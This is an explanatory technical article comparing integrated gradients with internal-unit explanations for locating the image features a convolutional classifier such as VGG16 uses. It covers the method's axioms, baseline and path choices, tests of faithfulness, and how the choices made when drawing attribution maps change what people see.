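# Integrated gradients and internal-unit explanations: which better locates the image features a convolutional classifier uses

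## What it means to locate the evidence a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a network can be very accurate even when its users don't know which parts of an image it relies on. If it labels a photograph "sports car", it may have used the wheels, the low roof or the road under the car, and users can't tell which from the label alone.

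Researchers have built many methods for finding out which image features a classifier used, and most produce a picture that highlights the important parts of the photograph. Some methods score the pixels directly. Others find the components inside the network that matter most to the label, then trace those back to the photograph. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) argued that the second approach gives the better answer, using a sports car as their example.

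### From pixels to a label

The network in that example, VGG16, has a simple structure. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) designed it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* and trained it on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes.

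The basic component is the filter, a small grid of learned weights. In the first layer of VGG16 a filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network multiplies each weight $w_i$ by the number $x_i$ beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

The result $a$ is an activation, and the computing element that outputs it is a unit. The filter moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats until it has covered the whole image. All the units that apply the same filter at different positions form a channel, also called a feature map. The first layer has 64 channels, and the deepest convolutional layers have 512.

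Filters in later layers take the previous layer's channels as input rather than pixels. Pooling between blocks of layers keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 square, which halves the height and width of the grid. Three rounds of pooling have shrunk the grid to 28 by 28 positions by conv4_1, the layer Leino and colleagues used. With 512 channels at each position, that layer has 401,408 units. Deeper layers have less spatial detail, but their channels are more selective. According to Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, channels respond to increasingly high-level patterns as depth increases.

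VGG16 ends with three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer outputs 1,000 logits, the raw scores for the classes, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. The calculation does not record which pixels made the "sports car" logit high.

Position does survive to some degree inside the network, because a convolutional unit takes its input from a limited patch of the image. That patch is the unit's receptive field. Its width follows from the width $k_l$ of the filter or pooling window in each layer and from the stride $s_l$, the number of positions the window moves at each step. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

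$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

A unit in conv4_1 has a receptive field 60 pixels wide. This patch covers about 7 percent of the image, and nothing outside it can alter the unit's activation. A picture of what drives the unit therefore can't extend beyond the patch, whatever the unit responds to. In the last convolutional layer the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image. These widths are upper limits, because the pixels in a receptive field do not all affect the unit equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence follows a bell-shaped curve and that only a fraction of the receptive field has a real effect.

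### Gradients and the two routes back to the image

Both families of explanation depend on the gradient. The gradient of an output with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple example of the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. For a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but standard software can compute it for all 150,528 inputs in one backward pass. It can also compute the gradient of a logit with respect to a hidden unit, or of a hidden unit with respect to the pixels.

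A gradient describes only how a classifier's score responds to very small changes in one image, and in deep networks it can be erratic. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed VGG16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster from frame to frame than the score did. A heatmap made directly from the gradient would contain that noise.

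Integrated gradients scores each pixel's contribution to a chosen output by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual photograph. These scores form an attribution map. The user does not have to choose which layer or units to examine.

To produce an internal-unit explanation, the analyst picks a layer and ranks its units by how strongly they affect the output. Leino and colleagues measured this by the average gradient of the output with respect to each unit over a chosen set of images. The analyst then works out which pixels drive each of the top few units, which gives a separate picture for each one. For an image of a sports car, the top two pictures showed a wheel and the side of the car. The explanation also depends on which output the analyst chooses. When Leino and colleagues asked why the network favoured "sports car" over "convertible",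 the top unit's region was on the hard roof.

### Where the object is and where the evidence is

The verb "localise" has two meanings in this field, and a method can do well by one and badly by the other. In computer vision it usually means marking where an object is, as in the localisation track of the ImageNet competition, and anyone can check the answer by drawing a box around the object. In work on explanations, it can also mean marking the pixels that the network relied on. Samek and colleagues point out that an expert couldn't mark these by hand without first understanding how the network decides, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

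The distinction matters because networks do not rely on objects alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that a feeder is fully visible in about 15 percent of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds, and partly visible in another 15 percent. They then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Two people checked all 1,000 classes and agreed on 322 such misleading features in 233 of them.

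In a typical photograph, classifiers get most of their evidence from the object and some from its surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reported that classifiers depended on backgrounds even when the object was in plain view, though newer models made better use of the foreground. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with plausible scenery. Six classifiers still named the missing object in 13.3 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. When models were shown the object without its natural surroundings, their accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points.

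Karjauv measured the same thing position by position, by applying the final scoring step separately to each cell of a network's last grid. Across three convolutional classifiers, 25 to 35 percent of images still had at least one background cell whose top class was the hidden object after the object was masked out. These figures may overstate the role of context, because a blanked-out region looks unnatural. In one photograph, an image generator had already removed the spider, but adding the mask still changed the top class of some patches of web from "spider web" to "garden spider".

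When a classifier relies on the background, a correct explanation should mark the background. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a classifier that labelled a land bird photographed against water as a "waterbird" because it relied on the water. An attribution map that marked the water and left the bird blank would correctly locate the evidence the classifier used, but it would fail completely if scored against an outline of the bird.

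The opposite error, in which a map matches the object's outline but contains no information about the network, is just as easy to produce. An edge detector picks out sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any classifier. On the same photograph, it would probably trace the bird neatly, since the bird stands out against flat water, and so match the outline well. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector output with real maps and found that it looked strikingly like the output of several popular explanation methods. It could also fall on the features that seemed relevant to the predicted class.

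The two meanings differ in practice in medical imaging, where the difference has consequences. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, a heat map that adds up a convolutional layer's channels, each weighted by its average gradient. They added a training objective that encouraged the heat map to stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. This moved the maps towards the tumours, and the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36 percent of scans, up from 27 percent.

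Akter and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered more to the output. The result was slightly better than before when they restored pixels to an empty image in order of their rank in the map, slightly worse when they deleted pixels in that order, and unchanged in a region-by-region deletion test. These two shifts were smaller than the spread between the five splits of the data, so they are not evidence of a real gain. It is also not clear that the maps should have moved towards the tumour, because earlier research on the same scans had shown that a model could predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour.

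In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar puzzle with a different collection of brain scans. Their heat maps typically put 4.2 times as much weight on a meningioma as an evenly spread map would, but only 1.7 times as much on a glioma, although the two kinds of tumour take up similar areas. Meningiomas have sharp margins, whereas gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. One conjecture is that the classifier uses this swelling, which lies outside the region marked as tumour. If so, an accurate map would score lower on gliomas than on meningiomas.

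### What "faithful" means

Faithfulness, the usual term for being right about the model, is defined by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to images. A map that highlights the wheels of a sports car is plausible because wheels are a sensible feature for recognizing a car, but it is faithful only if the network used them.

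They therefore advise against using human judgements of an explanation's quality, or labels that people supply, to measure faithfulness, because both bring in expectations about what the model ought to do. An explanation must also work for wrong predictions, like the waterbird, where the sensible-looking region is the misleading one. Taken strictly, this advice rules out using an object's outline to test faithfulness. Outlines still have some value as indirect evidence, mainly where there is independent reason to think the network relied on the object.

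A definition that mentions "reasoning" still has to be made measurable. Akter and colleagues take the common approach for attribution maps, which treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that altering the regions it ranks as important changes the classifier's output. The answer then depends partly on how the regions are altered, since graying out a patch and painting in scenery can give different results.

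Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. If a low roof counted towards "sports car" only when the wheels were also wide, a list of separate pixel scores could not fully express that. Partly for this reason, they expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

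Leino and colleagues wrote that an explanation based on internal units "more effectively localizes the features used by the network in its prediction" than one computed on the input pixels. This is a claim about faithfulness because it concerns the features "used by the network". A clear picture of a wheel therefore cannot establish it without evidence that the network's output depended more on that wheel than on the pixels a direct attribution map would have marked.

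## How integrated gradients assigns credit to pixels

A plain gradient can be zero for the very feature that produced a network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to correct this. They showed the problem with a tiny network that has only one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, which the units of VGG16 use, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$, and only $x$ can be responsible. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and an explanation based on it would give $x$ no credit.

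This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, scaled the brightness of thirty ImageNet photographs from zero up to normal. At each level it recorded the score that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional classifier, gave to its top class. The score levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at about 20 percent of full brightness. The logits and the activations in the middle layers levelled off too.

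Saturation can make a gradient map highlight the wrong pixels. GoogLeNet labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the network had not needed them. In darkened copies of the photograph, where the score still rose with brightness, the highest gradients were on the camera itself.

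### The calculation

Integrated gradients therefore collects gradients all the way from a baseline image to the actual one. For an image $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a chosen output $F$, the score of pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ gives an image's position on the straight path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along the path, so a pixel's score is its change from baseline to photograph multiplied by the average effect of changing it.

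In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the path is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, equal to the whole rise in the output.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network, but it can approximate it in five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the score of the predicted class, and a baseline.
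2. Make $m$ images at equal intervals between the baseline and the photograph. If the baseline is black, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel value in each of these images.
4. Average the $m$ gradients separately for each pixel value.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline at that pixel value.

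Written as a formula, this is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated gradients gives each pixel in a colour photograph three signed scores, one for each colour channel, which the user combines before drawing a map. A negative score means the change from the baseline at that pixel lowered the output.

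The scores have a known total, which gives users a way to check the approximation. A small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of each gradient times the change in that pixel. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. A black image usually produces a class score near zero, so with a black baseline the attributions add up to roughly the score the user wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5 percent of the correct value, and advised users to add more steps if it did not. In the one-input example, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96.

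A case with two pixels shows how the method divides credit. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$, an output that rises with the sum of the two pixels until it reaches a ceiling of 1. Let the image be $(1.5,\, 0.5)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The plain gradient at the image is zero for both pixels, because their sum of 2 is well past the ceiling. On the straight path the pixels are $(1.5\alpha,\, 0.5\alpha)$ and their sum is $2\alpha$, which reaches the ceiling at $\alpha = 0.5$. Until then both gradients are 1, and afterwards both are 0, so each averages 0.5:

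$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. A different path would have split the credit differently. If pixel 1 rises first, it reaches the ceiling alone and gets all the credit, whereas if pixel 2 rises first, each pixel gets 0.5. These splits also add up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which split is right.

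### Axioms instead of experiments

The 2016 paper reported an experiment that removed the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, a tenth of the image, from each of 150 photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the classifier's score more than removing those ranked highest by plain gradients. But the paper warned that removing pixels makes an image look unnatural, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

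"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) justifies integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any sensible attribution method should have, instead of the earlier tests on altered images. A bad result in those tests could come from the altered images, from a network that behaves oddly, or from a faulty attribution method, and the paper reports finding no experiment that could tell these apart. It also rejects measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a box around the object, because the network may use evidence outside the box. In one of its examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marked the leaf, which the network may have used.

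| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. |
| Sensitivity(b) | A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal design. |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. |
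| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

Plain gradients violate sensitivity(a), as the one-input network shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass scores backwards from layer to layer, violate implementation invariance. Explanations based on internal units violate this axiom by design, since the units are part of the implementation.

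Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms leave very little choice of method. They used a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, about how to share the cost of a joint project among its participants, to conclude that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. A path method adds up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image, and they argued that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

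*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first of these claims is false as stated. Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall when a participant asks for more, and to shares of those costs that are never negative. A classifier's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions can legitimately be negative and the theorem doesn't directly apply. The counterexample is a path on which a pixel's value moves past its target and comes back. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but it can give a pixel a negative score even when brightening that pixel never lowers the output. An average of one-directional paths, the only kind of path the theorem covers, can't do that.

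Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no pixel may get a negative score if the output never falls as pixels move from their baseline towards their actual values. They proved that, for smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) are exactly the averages of one-directional path methods. They extended the result to networks with ReLU units, under a technical condition on how often the paths run along the kinks in the function.

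Even the repaired theorem allows many methods besides integrating along the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Lerma and Lucas that other single paths satisfy all the original axioms, including symmetry, and are easy to compute. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a different set of axioms, published by Sundararajan and Najmi in 2020, once the same extra condition is added, so its uniqueness depends on which axioms one accepts.

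### Choosing a baseline

The baseline represents the absence of evidence. It sets both the starting point of the path and the difference $x_i - x'_i$ that multiplies the average gradient. With a black baseline, this difference is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets a score of zero however much the network relied on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves the black parts of the animal blank. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives pixels of that colour a score of zero.

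In the two-pixel example, changing the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0,\, 0.5)$ also changes both the total credit and its split between the pixels, even though the image and the function stay the same. Pixel 2 now equals its baseline value and gets no credit, and pixel 1 gets 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. A near-zero score isn't enough on its own, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that its "elephant" score becomes zero, and a map made with that baseline could pick up traces of the alteration. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, objects to the all-zero baseline because the early part of the path runs through images unlike any in the training data. Training hasn't constrained the gradients there.

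Each of the alternatives that Sturmfels and colleagues compared has a drawback of its own:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel value to whichever extreme is farther from the photograph. No difference is zero, but the baseline still contains a great deal of information about the picture.
- A blurred copy of the photograph is an intuitive picture of missing detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring, however, so smooth areas tend to get low scores.
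- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and get scores near zero.

Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces the problem of chance matches. When the baselines are random images from the training data, the method is known as expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

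Here $D$ is the collection of training images and $U(0,1)$ means that every point on the path is equally likely. The scores now add up to the output for the photograph minus the average output over the baselines. But the calculation converges more slowly because it samples both images and points on the path.

In one test, Sturmfels and colleagues applied expected gradients to a network trained on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct label. Removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients correctly marked the corner. An edge detector traced the digit instead, though a person would have found its output more convincing.

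No baseline has performed best overall. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and found that noise and training-image baselines outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline it resembles. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared maps with regions that people had marked. For an ImageNet classifier, agreement rose from 0.655 with a black baseline to 0.689 with the average of two random ones. For a classifier of diabetic eye disease, the same change lowered agreement from 0.833 to 0.791.

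### Why the scores scatter, and other paths

Maps from integrated gradients often look speckled whatever the baseline. In a photograph that a network labelled "house finch", Kapishnikov and colleagues found attributions on the bird but also many scattered across the rest of the image. They traced part of this noise to the path.

At any point on the path, the gradient has one component for every pixel value, but the change in the output depends only on their combined effect in the direction of the path. In one photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues analysed, this combined effect was close to zero after about 30 percent of the path, although the individual gradients remained large. Positive contributions from some pixels cancelled negative ones from others.

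Kapishnikov and colleagues found that those leftover gradients tended to stay similar along the path rather than vary randomly from step to step. Each pixel's share therefore did not average out, and pixels with no part in the prediction accumulated non-zero scores. The total is still correct because the spurious scores cancel, as when one patch of background gets $+5$ and another gets $-5$.

A path doesn't have to be straight. For any path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the image, the score is

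$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores still add up to the change in the output. Guided Integrated Gradients, the method Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed, uses this freedom to avoid steep regions. At each step it finds the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, picks the tenth of them with the smallest gradients, and moves only those towards the photograph. Because this path can wander far from the straight line, the user can add anchors, which are points where it has to rejoin the line.

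They tested the idea on loops, which are paths that leave an image, pass through two random points and return. They assumed that every pixel's correct score for a loop was zero, reasoning that each route has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of ordinary integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of the guided version, depending on the network. This shows that the guided scores depend less on the route, but not that they fall on the right pixels.

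Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared the maps with regions that people had marked. Each number below is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the marked region ranks higher than one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images (ResNet) | Diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
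| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

The guided path with 20 anchors beat the straight one on all three collections, but without anchors it did much worse on the retina images. On Open Images, a second large collection of everyday photographs, ordinary integrated gradients matched the regions people drew less well than the edge detector did. Grad-CAM did best of the six on ImageNet and worse than guessing on Open Images. Because people drew the regions, these figures are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

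Kapishnikov and colleagues ran another test without human markings. They revealed only the highlighted parts of an image and recorded how quickly the network recovered its prediction. On ImageNet with the Inception network, integrated gradients scored 0.499, the guided version with 40 anchors scored 0.551, and Grad-CAM scored 0.739.

The method in the table's third row changes the sharpness of the image instead of its brightness. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from a copy of the photograph so blurred that it contains no useful information and sharpen it step by step, so the user doesn't have to choose a separate baseline. They argue that Gaussian blurring only destroys features, whereas a path from random noise can create shapes that are not in the photograph, which the map may then mark.

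The blur path also shows the level of detail at which a network recognises an object. Most of the attribution for a "steel arch bridge" built up while the image was still quite blurred, and most of it for a "Maltese dog" came later, when fine detail appeared. In a photograph of a carton that the network labelled "eggnog", the blur path marked the printed packaging, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients marked the top of the carton. Xu and colleagues found that the network labelled similar containers as "water jug" when they had no print, which supports the blur path's attribution in this case.

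*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes another path, based on singular value decomposition, which splits a grid of numbers into patterns ranked by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture and noise. The paper's main test adds and removes pixels in order of their scores and records the network's confidence. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the spectral path scored 0.374, compared with 0.326 for the blur path and 0.240 for the straight line. It led in seven of the nine combinations of network and image collection, and took about 16 percent more computing time than the straight path.

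Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, avoid choosing a baseline image. They start from the photograph and alter it gradually, aiming for a point where the network gives every class the same probability, and add up gradients along the way. On six ImageNet networks, they compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including Geodesic Integrated Gradients (Salek and Enguehard, 2025), which derives its path from the network's gradients. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks in a test of whether the sizes of the scores match changes in confidence.

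On the more common tests, which depend mainly on the order of the pixels, the blur path scored highest among the ten older methods. On Inception, it scored 0.758 on the test that adds pixels, compared with 0.709 for FRInGe and 0.647 for the straight line. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the blur path may score well partly because the tests themselves blur the image. Any ranking of paths that relies on one way of removing pixels could be biased in a similar way.

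Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, also reduce noise while keeping the straight line. They average the scores over baselines drawn from points along the line, and they proved that uniform sampling cuts the variance from noisy gradients to a third. The averaging gives more weight to gradients near the finished image, where networks tend to be saturated. In the one-input example, it gives $x$ a score of 0.25 instead of 1.

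### What the axioms leave open about location

None of the axioms requires the pixels that mattered most to get the highest scores. Sensitivity(b) fixes the scores only of pixels that can never affect the output, and in a network like VGG16 nearly every pixel can affect it for some image. Sensitivity(a) applies only to images that differ from the baseline in a single feature, which photographs almost never do. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Symmetry does not depend on where two pixels lie in the image, and Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense for inputs with a spatial layout.

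The straight, blurred and spectral paths all satisfy completeness, but they can give different maps for the same network and photograph. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their path's mathematical optimality does not guarantee that its maps are faithful, and note that the straight line has no such guarantee either. Only experiments can show which path is more faithful, so the difficulty that led to the axioms in 2017 remains.

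A correctly computed score can also mislead someone who reads it as a prediction of how much the output would fall if that pixel were removed. The scores divide up the output's rise from the baseline. In the two-pixel example, pixel 2 has a score of 0.25, but setting it to zero leaves the output at 1, because pixel 1 is enough to reach the ceiling. Pixel 1 has a score of 0.75, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.5.

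*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Such a method can give a feature the same score in two networks that respond completely differently to changes in that feature near the actual image. The proof keeps the function fixed near the image and adjusts it farther away, towards the baseline, to give the score any desired value. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't guarantee that the output would stay the same.

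The theorem covers all sufficiently flexible networks, but integrated gradients might work better on the ones that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by changing single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range. Integrated gradients was little better than guessing at predicting whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to the pixel. Plain gradients and two other local methods did no better on images. For most photographs, a single pixel affects the output so little that this experiment is weak evidence about larger regions, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

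They advise stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model many times on altered inputs. For the sports car, that could mean altering the wheels in different ways and recording the logit each time.

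## How attribution scores are turned into pictures

Integrated gradients returns 150,528 signed scores for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Software turns these scores into a picture so that people can read them, but someone has to decide how it handles colour channels, negative scores and extreme values. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warned in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that a careless picture can mislead people even when the scores are correct. It can also distort a comparison between two kinds of explanation, because the same scores can be drawn to look focused or scattered.

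### One number per pixel

The first step combines each pixel's red, green and blue scores, which leaves 50,176 numbers. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, takes a signed sum, which preserves completeness. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues summed the absolute values instead.

If a pixel scores +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, its signed sum is 0 and its absolute sum is 6. A picture made from signed sums can therefore leave out a pixel whose colour mattered. Absolute sums avoid this, but they also prevent noise in the three colours from cancelling.

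### Sign, clipping and scale

The next choice is whether to show the sign of each score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values of plain gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested that the sign often depends on contrast. For example, a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball".

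Dropping the sign of integrated gradients scores mixes pixels that raised the output with pixels that lowered it. The 2017 paper kept the sign for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red over a grey copy of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their rims, and concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have shown the rims and interiors in the same colour.

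Extreme values cause a separate problem. In their 2019 visualization paper, Sundararajan and colleagues examined a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "fireboat". When they scaled the positive scores directly to brightness, the picture showed little more than the top 500 pixels, which held 7.7 percent of the total attribution. It highlighted the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the structure of the boat.

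The remaining attribution was too dark to see. Among the highest-scoring pixels that together held 75 percent of the total, the highest score was about 25 times the lowest. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the weakest of these pixels would have a level of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers the top 1 percent of scores to a common ceiling. This cut the ratio to 5 and raised the weakest of these pixels to about 50, which is visible, but the picture no longer shows differences among pixels that scored above the ceiling.

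An invented example with eight pixels shows how much these choices can matter. Four lie on a car's wheel and four on the road. The table gives each pixel's brightness as a percentage of the maximum.

| Pixel | Score | Positive only, unclipped | Positive only, clipped at 10 | Absolute value, clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel 1 | +100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wheel 2 | +10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
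| Wheel 3 | +8 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Wheel 4 | +6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Road 1 | +9 | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| Road 2 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Road 3 | +7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| Road 4 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The unclipped picture shows a single bright dot on the wheel. Clipping makes the rest of the wheel visible, but also two pixels of road. With absolute values, all four road pixels light up and account for 48 percent of the picture's brightness, up from 11 percent in the unclipped version, even though their scores add up to zero.

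Clipping rules that sound alike can also clip different numbers of pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, clipping at the 99th percentile affects about 500 pixels. By default, Captum clips the highest scores that together make up 2 percent of the total attribution, which is usually far fewer pixels. In the eight-pixel example, Captum's rule would leave every score unchanged, because the largest score alone is more than 2 percent of the total.

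Rescaling then fits the scores to the available colours. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the attribution library Zennit, describes two methods. Symmetric scaling keeps zero at the middle of the colour range, while the other method maps the lowest and highest scores to the two ends. With the second method, the colour for zero changes from image to image. Zero lies 8 percent of the way along the range for scores from −9 to 100, and a third of the way for scores from −50 to 100. Pixels with no attribution can therefore look mildly important.

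Rescaling each picture separately also hides how large the scores are. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed this with a network for handwritten digits. As they replaced its learned weights with random ones, the sum of the scores fell to almost zero, but the pictures still used the full range of brightness. Maps with small and large scores can look equally vivid unless they share a scale or each is shown with its total score.

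These choices also affect how experts judge the pictures. In the 2019 paper, five ophthalmologists compared clipped and unclipped pictures drawn from the same integrated-gradients scores for 87 retinal images, with two doctors judging each image. The clipped pictures capped scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the unclipped pictures by about two to one. They more often criticized the unclipped pictures for missing important features and the clipped ones for highlighting irrelevant features.

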